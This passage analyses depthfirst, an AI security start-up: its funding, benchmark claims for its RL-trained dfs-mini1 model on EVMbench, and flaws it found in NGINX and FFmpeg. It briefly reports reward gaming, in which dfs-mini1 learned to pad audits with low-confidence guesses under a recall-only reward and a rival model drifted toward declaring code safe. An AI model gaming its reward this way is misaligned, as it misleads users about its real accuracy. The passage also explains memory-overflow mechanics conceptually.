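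depthfirst did have one possible advantage over Anthropic's tool. CSIS noted that Claude Code Security works on source code and cannot easily determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a live system. depthfirst's product, at least as the company described it in mid-2026, attacks the running application before it reports anything.

### Customers, merged fixes and recall

The announcement named ClickUp, Lovable, Supabase, incident.io and Moveworks as customers. ClickUp and incident.io were new to the list since January. AngelList and Persona no longer appeared, but they may still have been customers, since the list was only a selection. depthfirst also mentioned Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, without naming them.

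The release called these firms partners and did not specify what they had bought. Such a list could include both a firm that scans all its code under a three-year contract and one that tries the product on a single repository. An outsider would want to know how many customers pay, how much they pay a year, and how many renew. Few renewals could have been due yet, because the product had become generally available only in late 2025.

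depthfirst also reported that developers accept and merge 80% of the fixes it recommends. This is the most informative of the commercial claims, because a developer outside depthfirst decides each time, and developers have good reason to reject code that might break their product. But the meaning of the figure depends on what the company counted. Suppose the system reports 1,000 findings, writes fixes for the 100 easiest, and developers merge 80 of them. The merge rate is 80%, and 920 findings still have no fix.

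The reliability of the 80% figure also depends on the sample size. If developers merged 8 fixes out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If they merged 800 out of 1,000, the margin would be about two and a half points either way, provided that no single customer supplied most of the cases. The kind of fix matters too, because updating an outside library to a safe version is often routine, whereas adding a permission check can require a developer to understand how the application should behave. depthfirst did not break the 80% down by type of fix or say how many fixes developers edited before merging.

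A merged fix can also come from a false alarm. If the invoice service already checked ownership in its middleware, an agent might overlook that and propose a second check on the page. A busy developer could reasonably merge the harmless change. This would raise the merge rate even though there was no vulnerability, so the 80% figure does not measure precision.

The boldest claim was that the platform delivers "many orders of magnitude higher recall" than other approaches, with a small fraction of the noise. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool finds, so it cannot exceed 100%. If depthfirst's recall were three orders of magnitude higher than a rival's, or 1,000 times as high, the rival could find at most 0.1% of the flaws.

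| Claimed advantage in recall | Rival's recall at most | Flaws the rival finds in 10,000, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| 100 times | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 1 |

These ceilings assume that depthfirst finds every flaw. If it finds 60%, a rival with a thousandth of its success rate finds 0.06%, or about one flaw in 1,700. A test would need well over a thousand confirmed vulnerabilities to measure that difference, because with fewer the rival would be expected to find less than one. If the rival finds none, as CodeQL and Semgrep did in the *ABSENTIA* test, the ratio is undefined.

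Some rivals clearly do better than that. Semgrep's model-based product reached 59.9% recall on the company's own test of invoice-type flaws, so even a perfect system would beat it by a factor of only 1.7 on those cases. The claim also seems inconsistent with depthfirst's own figure from January, when it advertised finding eight times as many real vulnerabilities as traditional static analysis. On the same code, finding eight times as many flaws means exactly eight times the recall, less than one order of magnitude. depthfirst did not explain why it changed the figure from eight times to "many orders of magnitude" 76 days later. It may have meant particular kinds of flaw that older tools almost never find, or used the phrase loosely. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Arghire repeated the claim.

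The customers and merged fixes came from a platform that depthfirst had built without dfs-mini1. Whatever their exact size, these commercial results show at most that a good harness around other companies' models can sell, so they are not evidence for training security models.

### XBOW and RunSybil

Two other companies that use AI to find vulnerabilities announced funding on 18 March 2026, 13 days before depthfirst. XBOW (2026), a Seattle company, raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026) treated the deal as a sign of investor enthusiasm for AI in cybersecurity. RunSybil raised $40 million, according to Goldman's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (2026).

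| | depthfirst | XBOW | RunSybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $80 million | $120 million | $40 million |
| Lead investors | Meritech Capital | DFJ Growth, Northzone | Khosla Ventures |
| Valuation | Undisclosed | Over $1 billion | Undisclosed |
| Company started | 2024 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Starts from | Source code | An attack on the application | An attack on the live application |

The products differ mainly in where they start. depthfirst's agents first read the code, while RunSybil's agent, Sybil, probes running software as a hacker would. On the invoice service, Sybil could find the flaw by swapping invoice numbers, without seeing the code. XBOW's platform also imitates real attack techniques, then validates the vulnerabilities it finds, according to Chowdhry's *XBOW* (2026).

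Attacking a live system can reveal problems that are absent from the code, such as a misconfigured server. A successful attack also proves that the flaw is real. But an outside attacker can miss a function that no visible page links to, such as an old export tool that still accepts requests. An agent with the source code can see that function and write the fix. The two approaches overlap, since depthfirst's product also attacks the running application.

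RunSybil's round shows how closely these companies' backers are connected. One investor was the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures, so Anthropic had a financial interest in a security start-up a month after launching its own security tool. Google's Jeff Dean, an angel investor in depthfirst's Series A, also backed RunSybil. Like depthfirst, RunSybil said it had Fortune 500 customers but declined to name them, though it named several start-up customers, including Cursor and Notion.

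XBOW's valuation gives only a rough idea of what depthfirst might have been worth. XBOW raised $120 million at a valuation above $1 billion, so its investors received at most 12% of the company. If depthfirst's investors also received 12% for their $80 million, they valued it at about $670 million including the new money, but their share may have been quite different. XBOW was also further along. It had raised a Series C, and SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation* puts its total funding at $237 million, about twice depthfirst's.

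Valuations in the field kept rising after March. In August, Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, raised $250 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). On 3 December, Riley's *Cyber bonanza* (2026) reported rounds of $140 million for Method at a $1.4 billion valuation and $370 million for Aikido, an application security company, at $4 billion. Aikido says it was valued at $1 billion ten months earlier. At that pace, even depthfirst's actual valuation from March would be a poor guide to its worth in December.

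## dfs-mini1: the security model announced with the round

dfs-mini1 was the only evidence depthfirst published with the round that training its own models was worthwhile. It is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that depthfirst trained further to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds by fixed rules. A larger model, dfs-large1, followed in the summer.

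Smart contracts are a convenient place to start because auditors publish reports on many of them, so a developer can collect code and a list of its known flaws. Flaws can also be costly, because an attacker who exploits one can take the contract's funds at once, and the owner usually cannot reverse the transfer.

### How depthfirst trained the model

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and continue training it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, it has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. This makes it cheap to run. depthfirst puts the price at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written.

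depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes what the company did with it. depthfirst ran thousands of sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, and gave the agent in each one a code repository to audit. The repositories came from past smart contract audits on several platforms. They covered four programming languages and averaged 50% more code than those in the test the company later used. The agent's only tool was a command line.

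After each audit, the agent received a reward that rose with the share of known flaws it had found. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. If a repository had ten known flaws, a report that identified three would earn more than a report that identified two. An all-or-nothing reward would have treated both as failures, and since agents rarely find every flaw, the model would have had little to learn from.

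depthfirst also limited the model to 32,000 tokens of text at a time, well below what gpt-oss-120b can handle. A large codebase does not fit into that space. The agent therefore stopped periodically, summarised its progress, and continued from the summary. The same model wrote the summaries, and depthfirst trained it on this task too. A summary that left out the one suspicious function would probably lead to a worse audit and a lower reward. As training went on, the model took more steps per audit and summarised more often, but wrote shorter summaries.

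depthfirst suggested that the limit may even have helped, because language models tend to reason worse as their input grows. That is plausible, but the company did not report a training run with a higher limit for comparison.

During training, the agent kept trying to install Slither, a static analysis tool for smart contracts. It would then focus on Slither's warnings, nearly all of them false alarms, and neglect the rest of the code. depthfirst explicitly discouraged this because it wanted the agent to develop its own ways of searching with the command line instead of copying a fixed method.

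Other researchers have also found Slither weak. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reported an F1 score of 4% for it. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The test included flaws that Slither cannot detect, such as price manipulation, but the tool also made many mistakes on the kinds it does cover.

Many developers of auditing agents still use Slither, however. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job, and 18 of them included Slither. depthfirst did not say how a model trained with Slither would have scored, so it is unknown whether letting the agent use it would have hurt performance.

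### What EVMbench measures

depthfirst tested dfs-mini1 on EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released on 18 February 2026. It contained 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, a platform where outside researchers compete for prizes by finding flaws. The benchmark has three modes. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the number of flaws in each, along with the best scores at launch, which The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* also reported.

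| Mode | The agent's task | Flaws | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audit a repository and report its flaws | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Remove flaws without breaking the contract | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Steal the contract's funds on a test blockchain | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0%, without explaining the change.

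depthfirst used only the Detect mode. The agent writes an audit report, and another language model, GPT-5, decides for each known flaw whether the report contains it. The score is recall, so false reports cost nothing. OpenAI acknowledged that when an agent reports something the human auditors did not, it has no reliable way to tell a new discovery from a false alarm.

Some of the flaws are very hard to spot. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the Detect test with 26 combinations of models, settings and harnesses, and only one found a flaw in the Coinbase Smart Wallet. The owners of a wallet could sign an instruction to remove the owner at a given position in a list. Someone could then replay the signed instruction on another blockchain, where the list might be in a different order, and remove the wrong owner. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and the program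 does not crash.

Peng and colleagues also tested the grader, GPT-5, on audit reports altered so that they no longer described the real flaws. It wrongly accepted 3 of 120, so it is fairly reliable on ordinary reports. However, they did not test it on long lists of guesses, which a recall-only score encourages.

The launch scores are now out of date. Peng and colleagues measured 47.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, close to the original result. In April, *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), from the blockchain security company Nethermind, reported 67% for the company's own product. Dria's *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench* reported 64.2% for Kai, a security agent that Dria had not specialised for smart contracts. Both figures come from the products' sellers, but they are well above any general-purpose model's score in a standard harness at launch.

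### Eight attempts and the cost claim

depthfirst's claim to have beaten the "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, at 10 to 30 times lower cost rests on a pass@8 score. The model audited each repository eight times and got credit for every flaw that appeared in at least one of the eight reports.

Extra attempts can greatly raise a score. If one run finds a flaw with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of eight runs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8.

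| Chance of finding the flaw in one run | Chance of finding it in at least one of eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

A model that finds each flaw in 30% of its runs would score about 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight. A model that finds the same three flaws out of ten every time would score 30% with either one attempt or eight. A single-run score therefore doesn't determine a pass@8 score, and depthfirst stated neither for dfs-mini1 in the text of its write-up.

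False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose a contract has ten real flaws, and each run reports three of them along with seven false alarms. Eight runs would find 9.4 of the real flaws on average. If every false alarm were different, there would be 56, and precision would fall from 30% to 14%. If the same seven came up in every run, precision would rise to 57%. The effect depends on how much the false alarms vary between runs, which depthfirst did not report.

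depthfirst also did not say how many attempts the rival models had. It wrote that dfs-mini1 at pass@8, meaning with eight attempts, exceeded "all evaluated frontier model detection". EVMbench's standard procedure grades the report from a single run, so the rivals may well have had only one attempt each.

Suppose one dfs-mini1 audit reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. At depthfirst's prices, that audit would cost $0.36, and eight would cost $2.88. A rival that cost 10 to 30 times that total would spend between $29 and $86.

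| Attempts by the rival | Implied cost of each rival audit | What dfs-mini1's win would show |
|---|---|---|
| One | $29 to $86 | Eight cheap audits find more than one expensive audit |
| Eight | $3.60 to $10.80 | dfs-mini1 finds more with the same number of attempts |

The first result would still be useful to a customer, who cares about flaws found per dollar rather than the number of runs. But it would not show that dfs-mini1 is better at finding flaws, because the rivals might also improve a lot with seven more attempts. The implied price gap per audit, 80 to 240 times, would be very large but is possible, since depthfirst attributed its savings to both cheaper tokens and shorter runs.

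The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Li, Yu and Wang (2025), in *VULPO*, gave several models eight attempts at judging whether a piece of code was vulnerable. Their small trained model scored slightly lower than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 with one attempt (68.3% to 69.2%) but higher with eight (97.9% to 94.5%).

depthfirst also described dfs-mini1 as "Pareto optimal", which means that no tested system was both cheaper and better. This is a weaker claim than it sounds. The cheapest system in any comparison normally meets that standard, even if it finds very few flaws.

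The comparison includes the cost of tokens but not the cost of checking reports. In the example above, the largest possible saving is about $84 per repository. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one extra false alarm that takes an hour to dismiss would cost more than that saving. Nethermind makes the same criticism of recall-only benchmarks, arguing that buyers choose a tool for its coverage and then pay for its poor precision. Automatic checks could reduce that expense, but the comparison should include their cost too.

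The result is also hard to attribute to training because depthfirst trained the model together with its own harness, and harnesses affect scores. When Peng and colleagues moved models from their makers' harnesses to an open-source one, scores rose in five of six comparisons, by up to five percentage points. The most informative control would have been gpt-oss-120b without depthfirst's training, run in depthfirst's harness and also given eight attempts. The difference between the two scores would have measured what training added on EVMbench.

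### More reports, and a test on other software

depthfirst was open about the model's main weakness. dfs-mini1 learned to report significantly more vulnerabilities per audit, and the number kept rising with more training. This follows from the reward. If the agent has a suspicion with only a 2% chance of being right, reporting it raises the expected reward slightly and costs nothing. Over many training runs, the model learns to include such guesses.

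Better recall can come from this habit as well as from better reasoning. depthfirst did not say how many reports the model produced or how many were correct, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed. The company planned to reward precision as well, and to train the model to prove each flaw by exploiting it.

Training on exploits could be difficult, because a model learns nothing from a reward for success if it never succeeds. Peng and colleagues gave five agents 22 smart contracts that attackers had robbed after mid-February 2026, and up to six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. depthfirst would probably have to start with easier targets, such as those in EVMbench's Exploit mode, or reward partial progress.

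depthfirst also tested whether the training helped with other kinds of software. Its internal benchmark, Deep Vulnerable Hard, consists of past CVEs in several programming languages. The harness, tools and code were all new to dfs-mini1. depthfirst reported that the trained model did "considerably" better than the untrained one, with both one attempt and three. Its staff read through the agent's work and saw it tracing untrusted data through the code to find missing checks, like the one in the invoice service.

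This matters more to the business than the smart contract result, since most of depthfirst's named customers write ordinary web software. But the company did not publish the test's scores, number of tasks or precision, or say how any general-purpose model performed on it. If the benchmark measures only recall, as EVMbench does, part of the gain could again come from making more guesses.

### OpenZeppelin's objections to EVMbench

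On 2 March 2026, four weeks before depthfirst's announcement, OpenZeppelin (2026) published a critical review of EVMbench. OpenZeppelin audits smart contracts and maintains a widely used library of code for them. Its researchers concluded that at least four of the benchmark's serious vulnerabilities were not real.

All four came from Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. In one, an attacker would supposedly make a balance fall below zero so that it wrapped around to a huge number, but the contract's programming language automatically cancels the transaction when this happens. In another, the attacker would reuse a signature on a different network, but the signature includes the original network's identity and would not be valid there. An agent would lose points for correctly dismissing these attacks and gain points for guessing them.

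Four errors among 120 flaws can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is enough to reorder the middle of the table. In Peng and colleagues' results, a system in ninth place with 34 flaws would have placed fifth if it had found four more. Four flaws would not have changed the winner, since Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 and the runner-up found 45. But OpenZeppelin reviewed only the most recent audits, so there may be other errors. It is unknown whether its review led OpenAI to reduce the count from 120 to 117.

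OpenZeppelin also objected that the results were contaminated, because the answers could have been in the models' training data. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and their reports are public. Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on data up to May 2025, and GPT-5.2 on data up to August 2025. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, but a model can still use anything it memorised in training.

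depthfirst stated that its training audits had "zero overlap" with EVMbench. This answers only part of the objection. It means that depthfirst did not train dfs-mini1 on the test, but gpt-oss-120b could have read some of the same audit reports before depthfirst began. The rivals could have read them too, and because gpt-oss-120b is older than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, it has probably seen no more of them. Contamination may therefore have raised all the scores without favouring dfs-mini1.

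depthfirst also did not explain how it checked for overlap. Smart contract developers often copy code from one another, so two repositories with different names can contain the same flaw. Excluding EVMbench's 40 repositories by name would leave such copies in the training data.

The results on the 22 robbed contracts suggest that memorisation does not fully explain the models' success. The thefts happened after every model in the test was released, yet Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 contracts for which its result could count, or 65%. That is higher than its EVMbench score, although each of these contracts had only one flaw to find. But Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools, which ranked second of 26 on EVMbench, came last of eight on the robbed contracts. dfs-mini1's rank could also change on new code, and depthfirst reported no test on contracts from after the model's release.

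### VulnLLM-R and VULPO

Two academic projects give better-documented evidence that small trained models can compete with much larger ones. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, and the VULPO model has 4 billion. Both started from open-weight Qwen models.

VulnLLM-R was trained mainly to imitate the written reasoning of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each analysed pieces of Python, C and C++ code eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they wrote hints about that type of flaw and had the models try again, which produced about 30% more training examples. They also removed examples that shared 20 consecutive tokens with the test set, a much more specific safeguard than depthfirst's statement about overlap.

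The finished model had a higher F1 score than both of its teachers and also beat OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even on Java, which it had not trained on. This supports depthfirst's claim that skill at finding flaws can transfer to unfamiliar code, though Java is closer to C++ than web software is to smart contracts.

Nie and colleagues then built an agent around the model and tested it on five complete programs from a US government competition. The agent found nearly as many vulnerabilities with this model as it did with o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and raised the fewest false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions as vulnerable. The test counted a flaw as found if the agent flagged any function that the official fix had changed, so flagging over half the program was an easy way to get high recall, and Claude would have looked much better if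 the test hadn't also counted false alarms.

The agent found 15 zero-days in the latest versions of five popular open-source projects. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that the maintainers did not yet know about, so the agent could not have relied on benchmark answers to find them.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, the method depthfirst used, and it made VulnLLM-R worse. The model earned the highest reward on vulnerable code only if it identified the exact type of flaw. Declaring the code safe was much easier, so the model did that more and more often and missed more vulnerabilities. dfs-mini1 instead tended to report flaws that weren't there, because its reward increased with every correct finding and wasn't reduced by false ones.

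Li and colleagues made reinforcement learning work by adjusting this balance. They trained VULPO on pairs of C and C++ functions, one from before a security fix and one from after, along with the surrounding code. A correct answer on vulnerable code earned a larger reward than a correct answer on safe code. If the difference was too small, the model missed many flaws, and if it was too large, false alarms increased. The model earned extra reward for locating the flaw and explaining it properly.

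| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 28.6% | 56.5% | 38.0% |
| VULPO, after training | 75.7% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 58.4% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.9% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 68.9% | 69.5% |

These figures show the same model before and after training, a comparison missing from depthfirst's account. Precision and recall both rose. VULPO also matched or beat DeepSeek-R1, a model about 150 times its size, on all three measures.

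VULPO's advantage was less impressive on new code, and a developer could not have relied on its answers. On 31 vulnerabilities from 2025 and their fixes, VULPO was right 57.5% of the time, while six other models scored between 44.8% and 48.4%. A program that always answered "not vulnerable" would have scored 50%. VULPO judged both the flawed and the fixed version correctly in 75 of 248 attempts, or 30%, compared with 41 for the next best model.

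Both projects show that training can make a small model outperform much larger ones on a narrow task. It is less clear whether such a lead lasts. The commercial models they were compared with date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old, and a company that builds on open-weight models starts some months behind the best closed ones. VULPO's task was also much easier than a full audit, because the model was given the relevant function and its context instead of having to find them in a repository.

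### Improving a general-purpose model without training

A system can also specialise without extra training. Dria says that Kai has no special training for smart contracts and no rules written for them. It makes several passes over the code, each for a different kind of flaw, and then a separate agent tries to confirm every finding. Kai scored 64.2%, nearly 19 points above the best launch score.

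Written instructions can help too. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the auditing skills they had collected, its EVMbench detection score rose by 22.8% with no extra computing. The main instruction file in a typical skill is only about 1,300 tokens, or roughly two pages. The benefit depended mostly on the strength of the underlying model. Of the seven combinations of model and harness in the study, only GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex used the skills in every audit.

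A fair test of dfs-mini1 would therefore compare it with a frontier model that has good instructions and a specialised harness. depthfirst's CyberGym experiment had shown how much a harness can improve a model's results. If the rivals on EVMbench ran in their standard harnesses, part of dfs-mini1's lead may come from the difference in harnesses.

Later in the year, *Shuttle* (2026) reported a test that avoided most of EVMbench's problems. Its researchers repeatedly revised an AI auditing workflow, then entered it in a live contest that ended in November 2026. The code was new, the organisers judged every report, and 896 researchers took part. The workflow found 6 of the 8 most serious flaws and 28 of the 64 medium ones, and 78 of its 84 reports were valid (92.9%). It finished third and won $1,136.

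## May and June 2026: the flaws found in NGINX and FFmpeg

On 7 April 2026, a week after depthfirst announced its round, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. These included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Through this programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits to search important software for vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. depthfirst, which had no access to the model, soon published two sets of vulnerabilities it had found, in the web server NGINX and the video library FFmpeg. It claimed to have found flaws in FFmpeg that Mythos Preview had missed, at a tenth of the cost.

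### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. Anyone who notices the missing ownership check in the invoice service can exploit it within seconds, but an expert may need days to turn a memory error into anything worse than a crash. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at exploitation. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that the model could combine separate vulnerabilities into complete attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

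Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the public evidence in June. It estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. This estimate applies to exploitation, because most of the benchmarks behind it measure exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch found the gain in discovery much harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, serious CVEs were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on searches for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had paid to run them.

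The data-transfer library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. If so, a company with older models and a good harness might still find vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not reported.

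### Five findings in six hours

NGINX receives requests from the internet and either answers them or passes them to other programs. depthfirst says NGINX runs nearly a third of all websites. F5, a networking company, oversees the software's development and sells a commercial version, NGINX Plus.

depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* describes how the search began. In mid-April one of the company's researchers was discussing the most exposed part of its own infrastructure with a colleague, and became curious about the web server underneath. On 18 April the researcher ran depthfirst's system on the NGINX source code. After six hours it had reported five memory errors. depthfirst sent all five to the NGINX developers on 21 April, each with an explanation and a proof of concept that the system had generated. The developers confirmed four of them three days later.

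| CVE | What goes wrong | Score given by depthfirst |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42945 | NGINX writes past the end of a buffer while processing a web address | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-42946 | After an incomplete reply from another program, NGINX calculates a length of about a terabyte and crashes | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-40701 | If an encrypted connection closes during a certificate check, NGINX later uses memory it has already released | 6.3 |
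| CVE-2026-42934 | While converting text between character sets, NGINX reads two bytes from before the start of a buffer | 6.3 |

Four correct reports out of five is a precision of 80%, far higher than the one in seven that Semgrep measured for Claude Code in 2025. But with only five reports, the system's true precision on code like this could be from about 28% to 99%.

It is unknown what share of NGINX's flaws the scan found, but it may have missed at least one. Indusface's *NGINX Under Active Attack* reports that a second serious overflow, CVE-2026-9256, became public within days of CVE-2026-42945 and was in the same NGINX component. It is not among depthfirst's four confirmed findings, so the scan missed it unless it was the unconfirmed fifth or was introduced by a later change to the code.

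The NGINX case is better evidence than the OpenClaw case that depthfirst's system can prove the flaws it finds are real. A person had to build the OpenClaw attack, but in the NGINX case the system produced an input to demonstrate each flaw. It is less clear whether a customer could have got the same scan. depthfirst's technical report describes an internal system that specialises in low-level software, while a shorter page for administrators, also titled *NGINX Rift*, credits the depthfirst platform. Neither names the models the system used.

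### The error behind CVE-2026-42945

An NGINX administrator can write rules that change the address a visitor requests. A company that has moved its service might use a "rewrite" rule to send requests for an old address to the new one, then a "set" rule to save part of the old address for its records.

NGINX prepares the saved text in two passes. It first counts how many bytes the text will need and reserves that much memory, called a buffer. It then copies the text into the buffer. This is efficient and safe as long as both passes treat the text the same way.

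NGINX replaces some characters in the part of a web address that follows a question mark. A plus sign, for example, has a special meaning there, so NGINX replaces it with a three-byte code. The program makes these replacements when an internal marker is on. A rewrite rule with a question mark in its new address turns the marker on, and the faulty code never turned it off.

When the set rule then saved part of the old address, the counting pass started from a blank state, with the marker off, and allowed one byte for each plus sign. The copying pass used the main state, where the marker was still on, and wrote three bytes for each. For a 100-byte text with 20 plus signs, NGINX reserved 100 bytes but wrote 140, and the last 40 overwrote whatever came next in memory.

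The error had been in NGINX since 2008. Each pass looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to follow the marker from one rule to the next to see the problem. The overflow needs a particular combination of rules, so a fuzzer that varied only the visitors' requests and ran NGINX with simple settings would also have missed it.

That combination starts with a rewrite rule that refers to part of the old address by number, such as $1, and puts a question mark in the new address. Another rewrite, set or "if" rule then follows. depthfirst calls this pattern common, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42945* stresses that it is not a default setting. Both can be true, since a new installation has no such rules but many administrators write them.

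The flaw affects open-source NGINX versions 0.6.27 to 1.30.0 and NGINX Plus R32 to R36. F5 fixed it on 13 May in versions 1.30.1 and 1.31.0 and in updates to NGINX Plus. Administrators who could not upgrade at once could avoid the flaw by referring to the saved parts of the address by name instead of by number. Many other products include NGINX, and GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists more than a dozen Red Hat products and versions that needed their own updates.

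### Why the same flaw scored 9.2 and 8.1

Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The flaw scores 8.1 ("high") under version 3.1 and 9.2 ("critical") under version 4.0. The basic answers are the same in both versions, but the formulas differ. An attacker can reach the flaw over the internet without an account or any action by a victim. The attack is difficult, but if it succeeds, it could give the attacker full access to the server program and its data. News reports mostly quoted the higher score.

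Version 4.0 also accounts for whether an attack depends on special conditions in the target's setup. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists these conditions as "none" in its entry *CVE-2026-42945* (2026), although the flaw is harmless without the right combination of rules. Both scores are also based on the worst outcome, in which the attacker runs their own code on the server. A crash would interrupt the service but would not expose or alter any data.

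nginx's own developers considered the flaws less serious. They rate CVE-2026-42945 "medium" in their list of advisories. They also rate CVE-2026-42946 "medium" and CVE-2026-42934 "low", each one step below depthfirst's rating.

The likelihood of the worst outcome depends mainly on address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard protection. It places the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to target. depthfirst demonstrated code execution with ASLR switched off. The company stated this in the first paragraph of its technical report, but on its page for administrators it says that a single request can achieve code execution and does not mention ASLR.

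Coopersmith's *NGINX ngx_http_rewrite_module vulnerability CVE-2026-42945* (2026) quoted F5's original advisory on the day of release, which limited code execution to systems with ASLR disabled. The later wording in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42945* (2026) also covers attackers who can bypass ASLR. depthfirst suggested that such a bypass was possible in theory, but its report did not demonstrate one. The maintainers of AlmaLinux, a version of Linux for servers, did not expect it to be easy to write a reliable exploit for systems with ASLR on. They still told users to treat the update as urgent, because crashing the server was easy enough.

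### Attacks after the disclosure

depthfirst published its report and demonstration code on the day F5 released the fix. Attacks began three days later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* reports that the security company VulnCheck detected the first attempts on 16 May. VulnCheck saw them on honeypots, decoy servers that exist to attract attackers. The nature and purpose of the attacks were still unknown, according to The Hacker News (2026).

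VulnCheck counted about 5.7 million internet servers running a potentially vulnerable version of NGINX, but expected far fewer to have the rules needed for an attack. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Critical NGINX Vulnerability Begins* warned that attackers could use the public demonstration code to disable ASLR. This contradicts depthfirst's report, which assumes ASLR is already off.

GCVE's entry includes a report from 19 May that the flaw had been successfully exploited, with a stated confidence of 70%. As of that report, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added the flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. So there is good evidence that attackers tried to use the flaw, but little evidence of how much damage they did.

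Publishing demonstration code so early lets defenders test their servers, but it also helps less skilled attackers exploit the flaw while many servers are still unpatched. Skilled attackers often don't need the code, because they can work out a flaw from the fix alone. Nobody has shown whether the attackers in May used depthfirst's code.

### The 21 flaws in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is about 1.5 million lines of C that read, convert and play video and audio. Browsers, streaming services and surveillance systems use it, often on files from strangers. Developers had fuzzed and audited it for two decades, and Google's Big Sleep, another AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had recently disclosed 13 vulnerabilities in it. Mythos Preview then found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it.

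In June, depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reported 21 further vulnerabilities, found for roughly $1,000 in total. For each one, the company's agent had produced an input that triggers it. depthfirst's list includes nine flaws with CVE numbers, though its summary says eight, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. The years below show when each flaw entered the code and come from HEAL Security's *21 0-Day Vulnerabilities in FFmpeg Enables Remote Code Execution Attacks*.

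| CVE | Affected part of FFmpeg | Year introduced |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39210 | Reader for the TS broadcast format | 2010 |
| CVE-2026-39211 | Image scaling | 2010 |
| CVE-2026-39212 | Command-line options | 2025 |
| CVE-2026-39213 | Writer for uncompressed video | 2023 |
| CVE-2026-39214 | Reader for tables of broadcast channels | 2003 |
| CVE-2026-39215 | Handling of blocks within a video frame | 2012 |
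| CVE-2026-39216 | Image output | 2012 |
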